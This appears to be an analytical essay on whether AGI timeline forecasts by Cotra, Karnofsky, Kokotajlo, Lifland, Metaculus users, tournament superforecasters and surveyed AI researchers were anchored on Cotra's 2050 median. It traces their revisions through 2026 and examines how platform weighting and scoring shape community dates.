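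She had expected the longest METR time horizon, at 50% reliability, to reach 24 hours by December 2026. Within two months, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reported that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours. But she left the chance of automated AI research at 10%. Several forecasters, including some who usually expected AI sooner than she did, had told her that this number seemed a bit high, and she wrote that it now felt about right again.

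Cotra multiplied one forecast by four but left a closely related one unchanged, which can look like holding on to an old number. She explained that research also takes judgement and creativity, which AI still seemed to lack, though she could no longer find a trend that ruled out automation that year. Her wording suggests that she had privately gone below 10% after hearing from the others and then come back up. If so, her published figures don't show two revisions, one of which was a response to other people's opinions. By the summer, so many AI proofs had appeared that she decided to rescore all ten of her qualitative forecasts five months early, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

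### Karnofsky

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today* has a table of the sources behind his 2021 guesses of the probability of transformative AI (TAI), which were just over 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. One row is for Cotra's model, which gives more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Other rows cover arguments about the burden of proof and a forecast based only on simple facts, such as how long people have been trying to build TAI.

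His number for 2036 matches the one in Cotra's row, and his other two are more cautious. The other sources seem to have moved his dates later than hers, whereas earlier dates now look right.

Karnofsky has since put the chance of AI this powerful at over 50% by about 2031, which is outside the range of views he was willing to respect in 2021. If both statements concern the same event, his probability for 2036 has risen from 10% to over 50%. By the rule that Carlsmith described, someone who gives an event a 10% probability should see at most a one-in-five chance of ever raising it to 50%. Either AI surprised Karnofsky a great deal or his original 10% was too low. Kokotajlo was following much the same public research, and his median in 2021 was 2029, which suggests that Karnofsky's low starting estimate explains at least part of the change.

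Karnofsky's two forecasts are too far apart to show whether he revised his date in many small steps or a few large ones. The date changed by nearly 30 years overall, so if he was anchored on 2060, the anchoring did not last.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, have reconstructed their medians from old posts and survey answers. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some early entries are for other events. Kokotajlo's late 2020 figure, for example, is for a "point of no return" after which people could no longer change the outcome. He inferred his first median from a 40% chance by 2040.

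| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
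| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's date was about 2050 before Cotra released her draft, so he didn't get it from the draft. By November 2020, after GPT-3 came out and around the time he was working through her spreadsheet, he had moved the date twenty years earlier. That is the opposite of the insufficient adjustment expected from anchoring. He then kept 2027 from the end of 2022 until early 2025. Forecasters in the geopolitical tournament who confirmed their old answers tended to be less accurate, but Kokotajlo said that events had mostly gone as he expected.

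Lifland's record looks much more like partial adjustment. He started from Karnofsky's figures, then moved his median earlier five times in a row, by 10, 12, 3, 3 and 1 years. He made the first move because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He no longer remembers exactly why he made the second, but suggests GPT-4 and "perhaps further digesting" Cotra's update, which was well over a year old by then. He attributed the third partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. So in at least some of these revisions, he seems to have been responding late to old evidence or following other people's opinions.

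Both men then moved their forecasts to later dates. Kokotajlo did so in February 2025, when he adopted an argument that Lifland and a colleague had been developing about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. Lifland moved to a later date that summer, after correcting errors in their timelines model and after a study found that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. If Lifland had still been anchored on 2060 in April 2025, the evidence would have pointed to a date before 2031, and his next revisions should have been toward earlier dates. HeLifted his forecast to a later date instead, and correcting a faulty model is enough to explain that.

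Several newspapers made this reversal look larger than it was by comparing 2027, the most likely year in the *AI 2027* scenario, with a median from the group's new model. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

### The revisions of 2026

In 2026 the group mostly reported dates for the automated coder, an easier milestone than AGI. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of this was a response to METR's release of a new version of its measurements and to the latest models keeping to the fast trend. But the authors also reanalysed data they already had, and Kokotajlo cut the length of task he thought an automated coder must handle (at 80% reliability) from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that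 change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2030 for Lifland and January 2029 for Halstead. These revisions were small and followed larger ones, as partial adjustment would predict, but the forecasters had also adopted a new method and clarified the question. From then on, their dates assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

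Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast coding uplift was growing partly reflected his colleagues' opinions. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the uplift's excess over 1 was doubling about every three and a half months, after the authors adjusted for an unusually strong model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that Kokotajlo used five months because he was partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. This was reasonable, since staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but in the group's simplest model it moved the forecast for the automated coder from 15 months away to 21.

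Three months later the dates moved sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was now making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August forecasts had implied that this was very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, put the chance of it happening by November at less than 4%.

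All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies slowed down substantially. By their definition, a company would prefer such AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The authors also gave chances of 35–65% that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

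A result that a forecaster thought less than 4% likely should change the forecast a great deal, so anchoring isn't needed to explain the size of the jump. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), however, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many of the new revisions felt like people correcting an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months, and he asked what anyone had expected METR to find. The five-month doubling time gives his complaint some support. Still, a company's account of its own success is weaker evidence than an outside evaluator's, and a forecaster can reasonably wait for the better source.

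In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) made the opposite complaint, that people were updating too quickly. METR's report was about automating AI research, but people with later dates had usually doubted a different step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that outperforms experts in every field. That step might depend on gathering data from the rest of the world. Someone with that doubt could accept all of METR's findings and barely change their date for superintelligence without being anchored.

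### Changed minds and changed membership

A group's average forecast can move when new people join, even if nobody changes their mind. If ten people say 2045, and ten newcomers who say 2035 join them, the average moves five years earlier. To avoid this, one forecaster drew a chart in April 2026 that follows individuals from 2023 onwards. It includes only people who had given at least two dates, with some indication of their uncertainty, for when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

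In 2023 and 2024, most of the forecasters on the chart moved their dates earlier. During 2025 most revisions were to later dates, including those by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, moved his date earlier over that year. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

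These forecasters did change their minds. The chart can't show how common such changes were, because someone whose view hasn't changed has less reason to publish it again. The chart's maker also had to treat somewhat different definitions as equivalent, estimate some of the ranges, and round the forecasts to four points in time.

Anchoring on 2050 would tend to produce a long run of moves towards earlier dates, so the two changes of direction are hard to explain that way. Overreaction fits the 2025 revisions better. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) points out that Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines about 40 benchmarks, had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, and that this continued through 2025. Forecasters who switched to later dates in 2025 therefore did so while the index was still rising at the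 faster pace. Wiblin, a podcast host, had recorded an episode on why timelines were getting longer, and the mood reversed as he was finishing it.

The obvious common cause of the shared revisions in 2026 is that AI progressed faster than forecasters had expected. Wiblin's list of surprises includes useful AI agents arriving about a year before he expected them and AI revenue growing faster than almost anyone had predicted. Together, the surprises on his list brought his AGI date forward by about a year, which he thought was typical of people who followed the subject closely. Christiano wrote in March 2026 that progress was at around the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2019 and 2021.

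When forecasters are surprised in the same direction for long enough, it suggests that their forecasts were too slow to begin with. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had been much too slow, and experts somewhat too slow. Company leaders were mostly the exception, being slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, although he was the only person on the chart who had moved his dates earlier in 2025. The forecasts that were too slow all missed the same burst of progress, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. Underestimating growth could also have produced these errors as easily as anchoring on an old median.

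Forecasters also reacted to one another. The maker of the chart treated other people's past revisions as a reason to revise again. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first used two well-known forecasts as reference points, placing their own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After working through the numbers more carefully, the commenter found that their dates were close to Lifland's for the automated coder and later than Lifland's for AI that surpasses top experts. By 2026, the dates most likely to influence a forecaster in this circle were the latest ones from the AI Futures Project, and anchoring on them would pull forecasts earlier than 2050.

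### Erdil and the later dates

Erdil is the best known of the people who still expect full automation in the 2040s. His record makes it unlikely that he anchored on Cotra's old median of about 2050. In 2023 his median for automating remote work was about 2063, later than hers had ever been, and he has since moved to the 2040s.

He also argues from different evidence. In one calculation, he estimated what the world pays each year for work that people could do remotely. He multiplied the American figure by four to get about $30 trillion, and reduced this to $20 trillion because fewer jobs elsewhere suit remote work. He then calculated when the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that level. If it kept growing exponentially, it would take seven to eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that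 pace adding $20 trillion would take 250 years.

Erdil's calculation does not use Cotra's comparison with the brain, so an error in her estimate of the training requirement could not carry over. But the calculation allows anything from eight to 250 years, and Erdil has to judge how quickly growth will slow. A familiar date could influence that judgement without appearing in the arithmetic.

A later reviewer of *AI Timelines* judged that AI had progressed much faster than in the scenario Erdil described as his median, and that Kokotajlo's expectations for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive. Erdil's move from 2063 to the 2040s is a reasonable response to the faster progress, but nobody can tell whether he has moved far enough without a record of what he would have forecast at each stage.

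The remaining case for later dates rests on questions that Cotra's report didn't try to answer in detail. Wiblin identifies four that separate people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away:

- how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself without help
- whether current methods can produce abilities such as original insight
- how far training on checkable tasks like coding improves performance on messier ones
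- whether a shortage of computation would limit research even after AI had replaced the researchers

People who give late dates for these reasons can say what would change their minds. Wiblin, for instance, is watching a café and a shop run by AI managers. He would move his date considerably earlier if they began to compete successfully with businesses run by people.

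## The history of AGI dates on forecasting platforms

Individual forecasters publish new dates months or years apart, so it is often hard to tell what prompted each one. On Metaculus, hundreds of people can change their forecasts on any day, and the site updates its community prediction as they do. If Metaculus forecasters anchored on Cotra's median, the community's date for AGI should have moved towards 2050 after she circulated her draft in September 2020, and towards 2040 after her update in August 2022.

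### Two questions with very different dates

People often quote a date from one of Metaculus's two main AGI questions as if it answered the other. The weaker question asks for a system that passes four tests, one of which is to explore all 24 rooms of the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger question, number 5121, asks for harder feats such as assembling a model car. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article from soon after the release of GPT-4, adds that both questions require the system to be able to explain what it does.

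Several people wrote down the dates as they changed. In *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), users of a forum for effective altruists argued about a sudden drop in the weaker question's date. Alexander discussed the same drop in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), and another blogger kept a half-joking diary of it, reprinted in *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament, lists both questions beside Cotra's medians. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023) and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, give the dates as they stood later.

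| When | Weaker question | Stronger question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| August and November 2020 | 2032 | | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| About early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
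| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| 24 March 2023 | About 2025 | About 2033 | Chris_Leong |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
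| Early 2025 | | 2031 | 80,000 Hours |
| February 2026 | | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |

Only about 20 people had answered the weaker question when its forecast stood at 2050. That was months before Cotra's draft, so they did not get the date from her. The number of forecasters grew to 354 by April 2022 and 747 by 2023, and the stronger question had nearly 2,000 forecasts by February 2026. The February forecast predates the rapid progress later that year, so it is a poor guide to what the community thinks now.

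The Metaculus date of 2052 that Alexander matched with Cotra's in early 2022 fits only the stronger question in the table, because the weaker question's date was in the 2040s.

### Whether AGI was fifty years away in 2020

80,000 Hours writes that the forecast fell "from a median of 50 years away as recently as 2020". Its description of the question mentions robotics, so the figure refers to the stronger question. The weaker question's date was 30 years away in early 2020 and 12 years away by August.

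The figure may come from a chart that the investment company ARK Invest (2024) made with Metaculus data. The chart shows that the expected wait for AGI was 80 years before GPT-3, then fell to 50, 34, 18 and finally 8 years in January 2024. The last three numbers agree well with other records of the stronger question: 34 years from 2022 is 2056, 18 years from late 2022 is 2040, and 8 years from January 2024 is 2032.

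The 50-year figure is harder to confirm. Fifty years from 2020 is 2070, and a commenter on Chris_Leong's post, looking at a plot of the stronger question, saw the date move later throughout 2021. If the date started at 2070 and moved later, it then had to move earlier by well over a decade in a few months to reach the 2050s by early 2022. That could have happened, but the figure may also not be a median. ARK calls its first figure an average, and 80,000 Hours uses "mean" in a caption and "median" in the text.

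The mean can be much later than the median when a few people give very late dates. Suppose five forecasters say 2035, 2040, 2045, 2080 and 2150. Their median is 2045, but their mean is 2070. A community mean of 2070 would therefore not show that the community's median was later than Cotra's.

The fifty-year figure could therefore be misleading as a test for anchoring. A later move from 2070 to the 2050s would look like a shift towards Cotra's date, but at the start of autumn 2020 the forecast on the weaker question was about 18 years earlier than her median.

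### The rise of 2021

The weaker question's date was 2032 in both August and November 2020, so Cotra's draft had no visible effect in its first two months. But over the next eleven months, the date moved to 2047. Nothing else in the Metaculus record looks as much like a pull towards 2050.

Time passing without AGI would explain a year or so of the change. The rest is puzzling because, as the commenter who noticed the rise in the stronger question's date pointed out, AI research in 2021 mostly seemed to confirm that larger models kept improving. Another forecaster wondered whether people had been expecting GPT-4 and lost confidence when it did not appear. It is also suspicious that the date for a test for a fairly capable chatbot ended up within three years of Cotra's date for AI that transforms the economy.

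But a slow drift is difficult to attribute to one report. Cotra's influence might have spread gradually, since Karnofsky was publicising her model in the summer of 2021. New users with later dates could also have produced the same curve without reading either of them. The 2050 date from early 2020 shows that some Metaculus users considered a mid-century date plausible before Cotra gave one.

### The fall of 2022

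In spring 2022, the weaker question's date dropped from 2043 to 2039 within a week, and it kept falling. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. The drop coincided with the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's large language model PaLM, and a paper on the Chinchilla model showing that developers had been training their models inefficiently.

Alexander doubted that these developments justified the change. They had halved the forecast time to AGI, from about 20 years to about 10, although he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade. He raised another possibility, an *information cascade*, in which people follow others' opinions and so make those opinions look better supported than they are. That month Yudkowsky had posted a despairing essay on LessWrong, a website that many of Metaculus's AI forecasters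 read. Alexander noted that an earlier debate on the site had shifted a related forecast by a few percentage points.

The models, the essay and a wave of new forecasters all arrived within weeks of each other, so the timing cannot distinguish between these explanations. Cotra's update could not have started the fall in the Metaculus date, because she did not publish it until August, and her original report had already been available for a year and a half when the fall began. Metaculus users moved their date before she moved hers, as one would expect if both were responding to the same research.

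The stronger question seems to match her update better. Its median on 31 October 2022 was 2040, the same as her new date. However, one reader of the plot thought that most of the drop had come early in 2022, with little change afterwards, so the community was probably close to 2040 before she published. By the following spring the date was in the early 2030s. A forecast that moves from 2057 to 2031 in about a year will match many people's medians along the way. The weaker question was already at 2029 when she chose 2040, and it then moved further from her date.

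Model releases don't explain every movement either. Nine days after the launch of ChatGPT, the blogger with the diary rechecked the weaker question and concluded that the launch had not changed its date much. The date on the stronger question, by contrast, shifted earlier by about eight years between October 2022 and the months after GPT-4's release.

In March 2023, a commenter under Chris_Leong's post fitted a line to the stronger question's history and found that the forecast date was getting 5.5 years earlier each year. If that trend had continued, the forecast date would have matched the current date in October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts since the start of 2022 put that match on 31 October 2023.

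Partial adjustment would also have kept moving the date earlier, though more slowly. Instead, the date stayed near 2031 until early 2025 and then moved later by two years. Whatever slowed the community's revisions before 2022, there is little sign that in 2023 the old median was still keeping its date from moving earlier.

### How a small number of forecasters can change the date

Hundreds of forecasters need not change their minds for the community prediction to fall. Metaculus keeps the latest forecast from each person, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives more weight to newer ones. The weights follow the formula

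weight of forecast i = e^√i

where i is 1 for the oldest forecast and n for the newest. As a rule of thumb, about √n new forecasts are enough to change the result substantially on a question with n forecasters.

For the weaker question in spring 2022, n was 298 and √n was about 17. If 18 newcomers had then answered, they would have made up 6% of the forecasters and held about 42% of the weight. Suppose for simplicity that everyone gives a single date and all the newcomers choose very early ones. The combined median would fall to about the 14th percentile of the earlier forecasters' weighted dates. In the week when the median actually fell by four years, Metaculus received slightly fewer than 18 forecasts.

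The number of forecasters on that question rose from 284 to 354 in about a month. With 354 forecasters, the 70 newest forecasts hold about 87% of the weight. Some of those would have come from existing users revising their dates, but if they all came from newcomers, nearly the whole drop could have happened without anyone changing their mind. A commenter in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* suspected that hype and panic had attracted the new forecasters. The histories of individual users would show whether that was right, because they would show whether those who had answered in 2021 revised their dates.

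The weighting also makes it hard for an old date to persist on a busy question, but forecasts on a quiet one can become outdated. In July 2020, Metaculus (2020) asked users to predict what date top forecasters would give for AGI on 1 July 2022. The question attracted 81 people and closed on 26 April 2022 with a median answer of May 2035. Five days earlier, the weaker question's date had already fallen to January 2032. The eventual answer was June 2030, so the community was wrong by five years about what forecasters would say only two months later. Many of the 81 had probably not returned to revise their answers.

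Metaculus now withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user confirms it or chooses another interval. On a question open for 50 years, a forecast can still stand for five years without confirmation.

### Copying the displayed median

*Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) explains that Metaculus forecasters can see the community's median and quartiles when they enter their own forecasts. Metaculus hides these figures when a question first opens because the earliest forecasts might bias later ones. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) reports that, for questions on the 2022 outbreak, the site revealed the combined forecast once ten people had answered. If the AGI questions followed the same rule, about half of the 20 people behind the 2050 date and nearly everyone since could have seen an earlier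 median. The display is on by default, but users can turn it off.

Forecasters may also have had a reason to copy the community average. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that some scoring systems reward people for entering that average even if they know nothing about the question, because the average usually scores better than the typical forecast behind it. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, and each is scored by the squared difference from the outcome, where lower is better. If the event happens, they score 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, an average of 0.31. Somebody who copied the mean of 50% would score 0.25. The average score and the copier's score are the same if the event doesn't happen.

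One of the two researchers, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought someone could reach the top 100 within months just by copying the median. They warned that copying makes the community prediction "sticky", because people who do it on hundreds of questions rarely return to update their forecasts. They were less worried about newcomers who start from the median and adjust it slightly, since even small changes can add information.

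Metaculus has since replaced those points with other scores, though forecasters can still do well on some of them by copying the community forecast. The incentive to copy is also weak on an AGI question because nobody will learn the answer for years. A forecaster who stays near the displayed date is more likely to be deferring to the community, or unsure where else to start, than trying to earn a better score.

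Some evidence points against widespread copying. Across short-term yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, the middle half of the forecasts covered about 22 percentage points when four people had answered and 21 when 32 had. If later users had increasingly copied the median, that range should have narrowed. The direction of one change in the community prediction also did not predict the direction of the next, as it would have if users had adjusted only partway from the existing median. Users did choose the exact median unusually often, even when it wasn't a multiple of five. These questions resolved within a year, though, and people usually have more of their own evidence about near-term events than about AGI.

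A randomised experiment on a prediction market came closer to testing the effect of the display itself. In *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market* (2014), half the people who registered had to give a lowest, highest and best estimate before they could see the market's history or change its forecast. The others used the normal interface. The researchers expected the extra step to improve accuracy, but once people had seen the history, the two groups behaved similarly. The researchers interpreted this as a lack of anchoring, but it could also mean that people abandoned their own estimates as soon as they saw the market's. The extra step also put many people off, since only 80 went on to edit a forecast, compared with 145 in the normal group.

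The dates on Metaculus's AGI questions seem inconsistent, which suggests that forecasters paid more attention to each displayed date than to how the dates fitted together. In March 2023, the stronger question's date was about eight years after the weaker one's. On another Metaculus question, the community expected superintelligence only 42.6 months after weak AGI, although a superintelligence should be able to pass the stronger question's tests. Different users may have answered each question, and the gap between two medians need not equal the median gap, but eight years and three and a half are still hard to reconcile. A forecaster who started from the displayed date could easily have missed the conflict.

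Metaculus could measure the effect directly by hiding the community's date from a random half of new forecasters on the AGI questions. If that half's answers were more spread out than the other half's and had a different median, seeing the community's date would be the cause.

### What traders on Manifold expected

On a market, someone who thinks a sudden move is mistaken can bet against it, whereas Metaculus automatically gives the newest forecasts more weight. Manifold, where people bet with play money, has a market that copies the wording of Metaculus's stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. At one point its expected date was 2036, three years later than the Metaculus median as it stood in February 2026. But only 23 people had traded, and they could easily have looked up the Metaculus community's date, since the market's description identified it as a mirror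 of a Metaculus question. The expected date is also a mean, which late dates would push beyond the median.

Another Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, quoted the Metaculus date of 18 October 2025 in its description. Anyone who accepted that date should have put the chance of weak AGI by the end of the year slightly above 50%, but traders at one stage gave it 29%. The market's test was different, since it required industry experts to agree that weak AGI had arrived, so part of the gap may reflect doubts about the judges. One trader bet against it because a single system would have to do all the tasks and one of them was Montezuma's Revenge.

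## Panels and surveys that reached other dates

Almost everyone who has forecast AGI on Metaculus could see an earlier forecast when they entered their own, so the site has no unexposed group to compare them with. Panels and surveys allow a rough comparison because some participants were more likely than others to know Cotra's report. If everyone who saw her median of 2050 moved toward it, the groups more likely to know the report should have given dates closer to 2050 than the other groups did.

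| Group | Asked in | Event | Median | Knowledge of Cotra's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | About 2061 | None, since she had not written it |
| AI researchers | 2022 | The same | 2059 | Probably rare |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | One system passes four tests | 2060 | Some knew it |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | The same | 2046 | Some probably knew it |
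| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | Probably rare |
| Panel of experts | 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens by 2100 | Unknown |
| Panel's superforecasters | 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens by 2100 | Unknown |

People were not randomly assigned to these groups, and the events differ, so a gap of a few years between two rows means little. Still, knowledge of the report is a poor predictor of who gave a date near 2050, and the year of the forecast is a better one. Apart from the tournament experts, every group gave a date close to 2060 in forecasts made up to 2022 and a date close to 2050 in later forecasts.

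### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, about half were superforecasters and the rest were specialists in AI, other threats to humanity, or existential risk in general. They refined their forecasts over four stages by working in teams, and each team wrote a summary of its arguments. The institute offered prizes for good arguments. Because nobody could wait until 2060 to score the long-run questions, the institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly predicting other forecasters' answers. Even someone who doubted a well-known date could therefore use it to help predict what others would answer.

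*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports forecasts of when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The median was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered, and both groups were very unsure. The superforecasters' 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120.

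Some participants knew Cotra's work. In its summary, one team mentioned that she had recently moved her date earlier, and also listed Karnofsky's probabilities, the Metaculus dates and the latest survey of AI researchers. It added that, without strong arguments to the contrary, it might be wise to "defer somewhat" to people such as Cotra and Kurzweil who had studied the question for a long time. Another team objected that her method assumes no major bottlenecks lie ahead. These summaries don't show whether the organisers gave her report to everyone, but the organisers knew it well enough to write several questions that matched inputs to her model.

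The teams cited Cotra as a reason to expect AI sooner. Anchoring on her 2020 median of 2050 makes a forecast earlier for anyone who would otherwise have given a later date, so it can't have delayed theirs. If the superforecasters gave that median a weight of 0.3 and ended at 2060, they would have said about 2064 on their own. If they were using her new median of 2040, their own date must have been later still.

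At least one team also considered a well-known forecast and argued that it was too early. The team that suggested deferring to Cotra noted that Metaculus had a median of 2043 for a harder set of tests, which implied an even earlier date for the tournament's question. But it thought the Metaculus community was underestimating how difficult it would be to build one system with all the abilities those tests required.

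The superforecasters' estimates converged during the tournament. The standard deviation of their individual medians for the four tests fell by 38%, while the AI specialists' rose by 35%. There were only nine AI specialists, so one or two people could have caused that rise. The superforecasters may have persuaded or simply followed one another, but they converged on a date ten years later than Cotra's original median. The group's median at each stage would show whether they moved towards or away from 2050 as the teams discussed her work.

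The experts look more like a group that had anchored on Cotra's date. They gave a median probability of 45.5% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would have affirmed by 2050 that AGI exists, and her model gives about a 46% chance that TAI will be affordable by then. Their figures match hers less well for 2030 (3% against her 8%) and 2100 (85% against her 78%). People who remembered only her headline date would produce this pattern, but no more than 15 experts answered, so it could easily be a coincidence.

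After the tournament, the institute asked participants about transformative AI, which it defined as economic growth above 15% in a single year, half the rate Cotra used as a yardstick. The median superforecaster gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070, and the median expert gave 16%. The superforecasters gave only a 3% chance by 2100, which is inconsistent because the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. They had no reward for accuracy this time and may have answered carelessly. Even so, both groups' answers on the event most like the one Cotra forecast were far below a 50% chance by 2050.

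### Superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* used the matching questions to replace Cotra's trends in prices, spending and algorithms with the superforecasters' median forecasts. It kept Cotra's training requirement because the tournament had no question about it.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (her 2022 revision) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
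| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With these inputs, the model gives about a 3% chance that somebody could afford to train TAI by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100. Cotra's inputs give 8%, 46% and 78%. Using the ends of the superforecasters' 90% ranges that favour early TAI raises the 2050 figure only to 32%.

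The institute's two write-ups give different median dates based on these inputs, about 2090 in Hadshar's and about 2080 in the other. The probability is 35% by 2070 and about 60% by 2100. Linear interpolation between those figures puts the median at about 2088, which supports the later date.

The superforecasters did not forecast this date themselves. Many of them would have rejected the model, and the tournament's questions didn't match its inputs exactly. For example, the tournament asked for the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Its question about algorithms covered only image recognition up to 2030. Hadshar tried a slower rate of algorithmic progress than the superforecasters' answers implied to account for this, and the results barely changed.

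The exercise shows that the superforecasters had not absorbed Cotra's assumptions along with her date. Their spending forecast was the main reason the result came out later. At the spending growth they forecast, the largest training run of 2050 would cost about $300 million, less than a third of what Cotra expected for 2025.

Many of the superforecasters reached that figure by estimating the cost of the largest training runs at the time and applying a modest multiplier. One argument in the team summaries was that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Cotra had instead started from how much a company could raise if it thought it could build a transformative model, using technology companies' cash and the cost of the Apollo and Manhattan projects as guides. If the superforecasters adjusted current costs too little, they were still anchored, but on the cost of training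 in 2022.

The tournament's superforecasters predicted that the largest training run in 2024 would cost $35 million, which was too low. In a companion post, *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, Hadshar compares this with Epoch AI's estimate that the largest run had already cost $60 million by 2023. The experts predicted $60 million for 2024, which was also too low, but by less.

The experts' inputs were generally closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but both groups' inputs produced similar results in her model, with TAI arriving near 2090. Yet the experts' median for the four tests was 2046. Those tests are easier than TAI, but that may not explain a gap of more than forty years. The experts probably either thought that training would need far less computation than Cotra estimated, or based their dates on something other than a calculation like hers, which could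 include other people's dates.

Results on shorter-range questions make it harder to blame slow forecasts on Cotra's median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the tournament's questions about four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and AI specialists had given them 24.6%. For an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, so the superforecasters' difficulty was with AI in particular. Their long-range dates were the furthest of any group's from Cotra's median of 2050, and they still expected too little progress, so anchoring on that median was not needed to make forecasts too slow.

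### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace and her colleagues have repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Most of the researchers they contacted had published at major machine-learning conferences, and few had much reason to read a draft report from a foundation. The researchers' answers are therefore the best available guide to what forecasters would have said without that report.

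The median forecast in the 2016 survey by Grace's team was 2061, 45 years away. Surveys by other researchers gave similar or later dates before Cotra's report came out. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists 2068 from a 2018 survey and 2060 from a 2019 survey. When Grace's team repeated its survey in 2022, the median was 2059.

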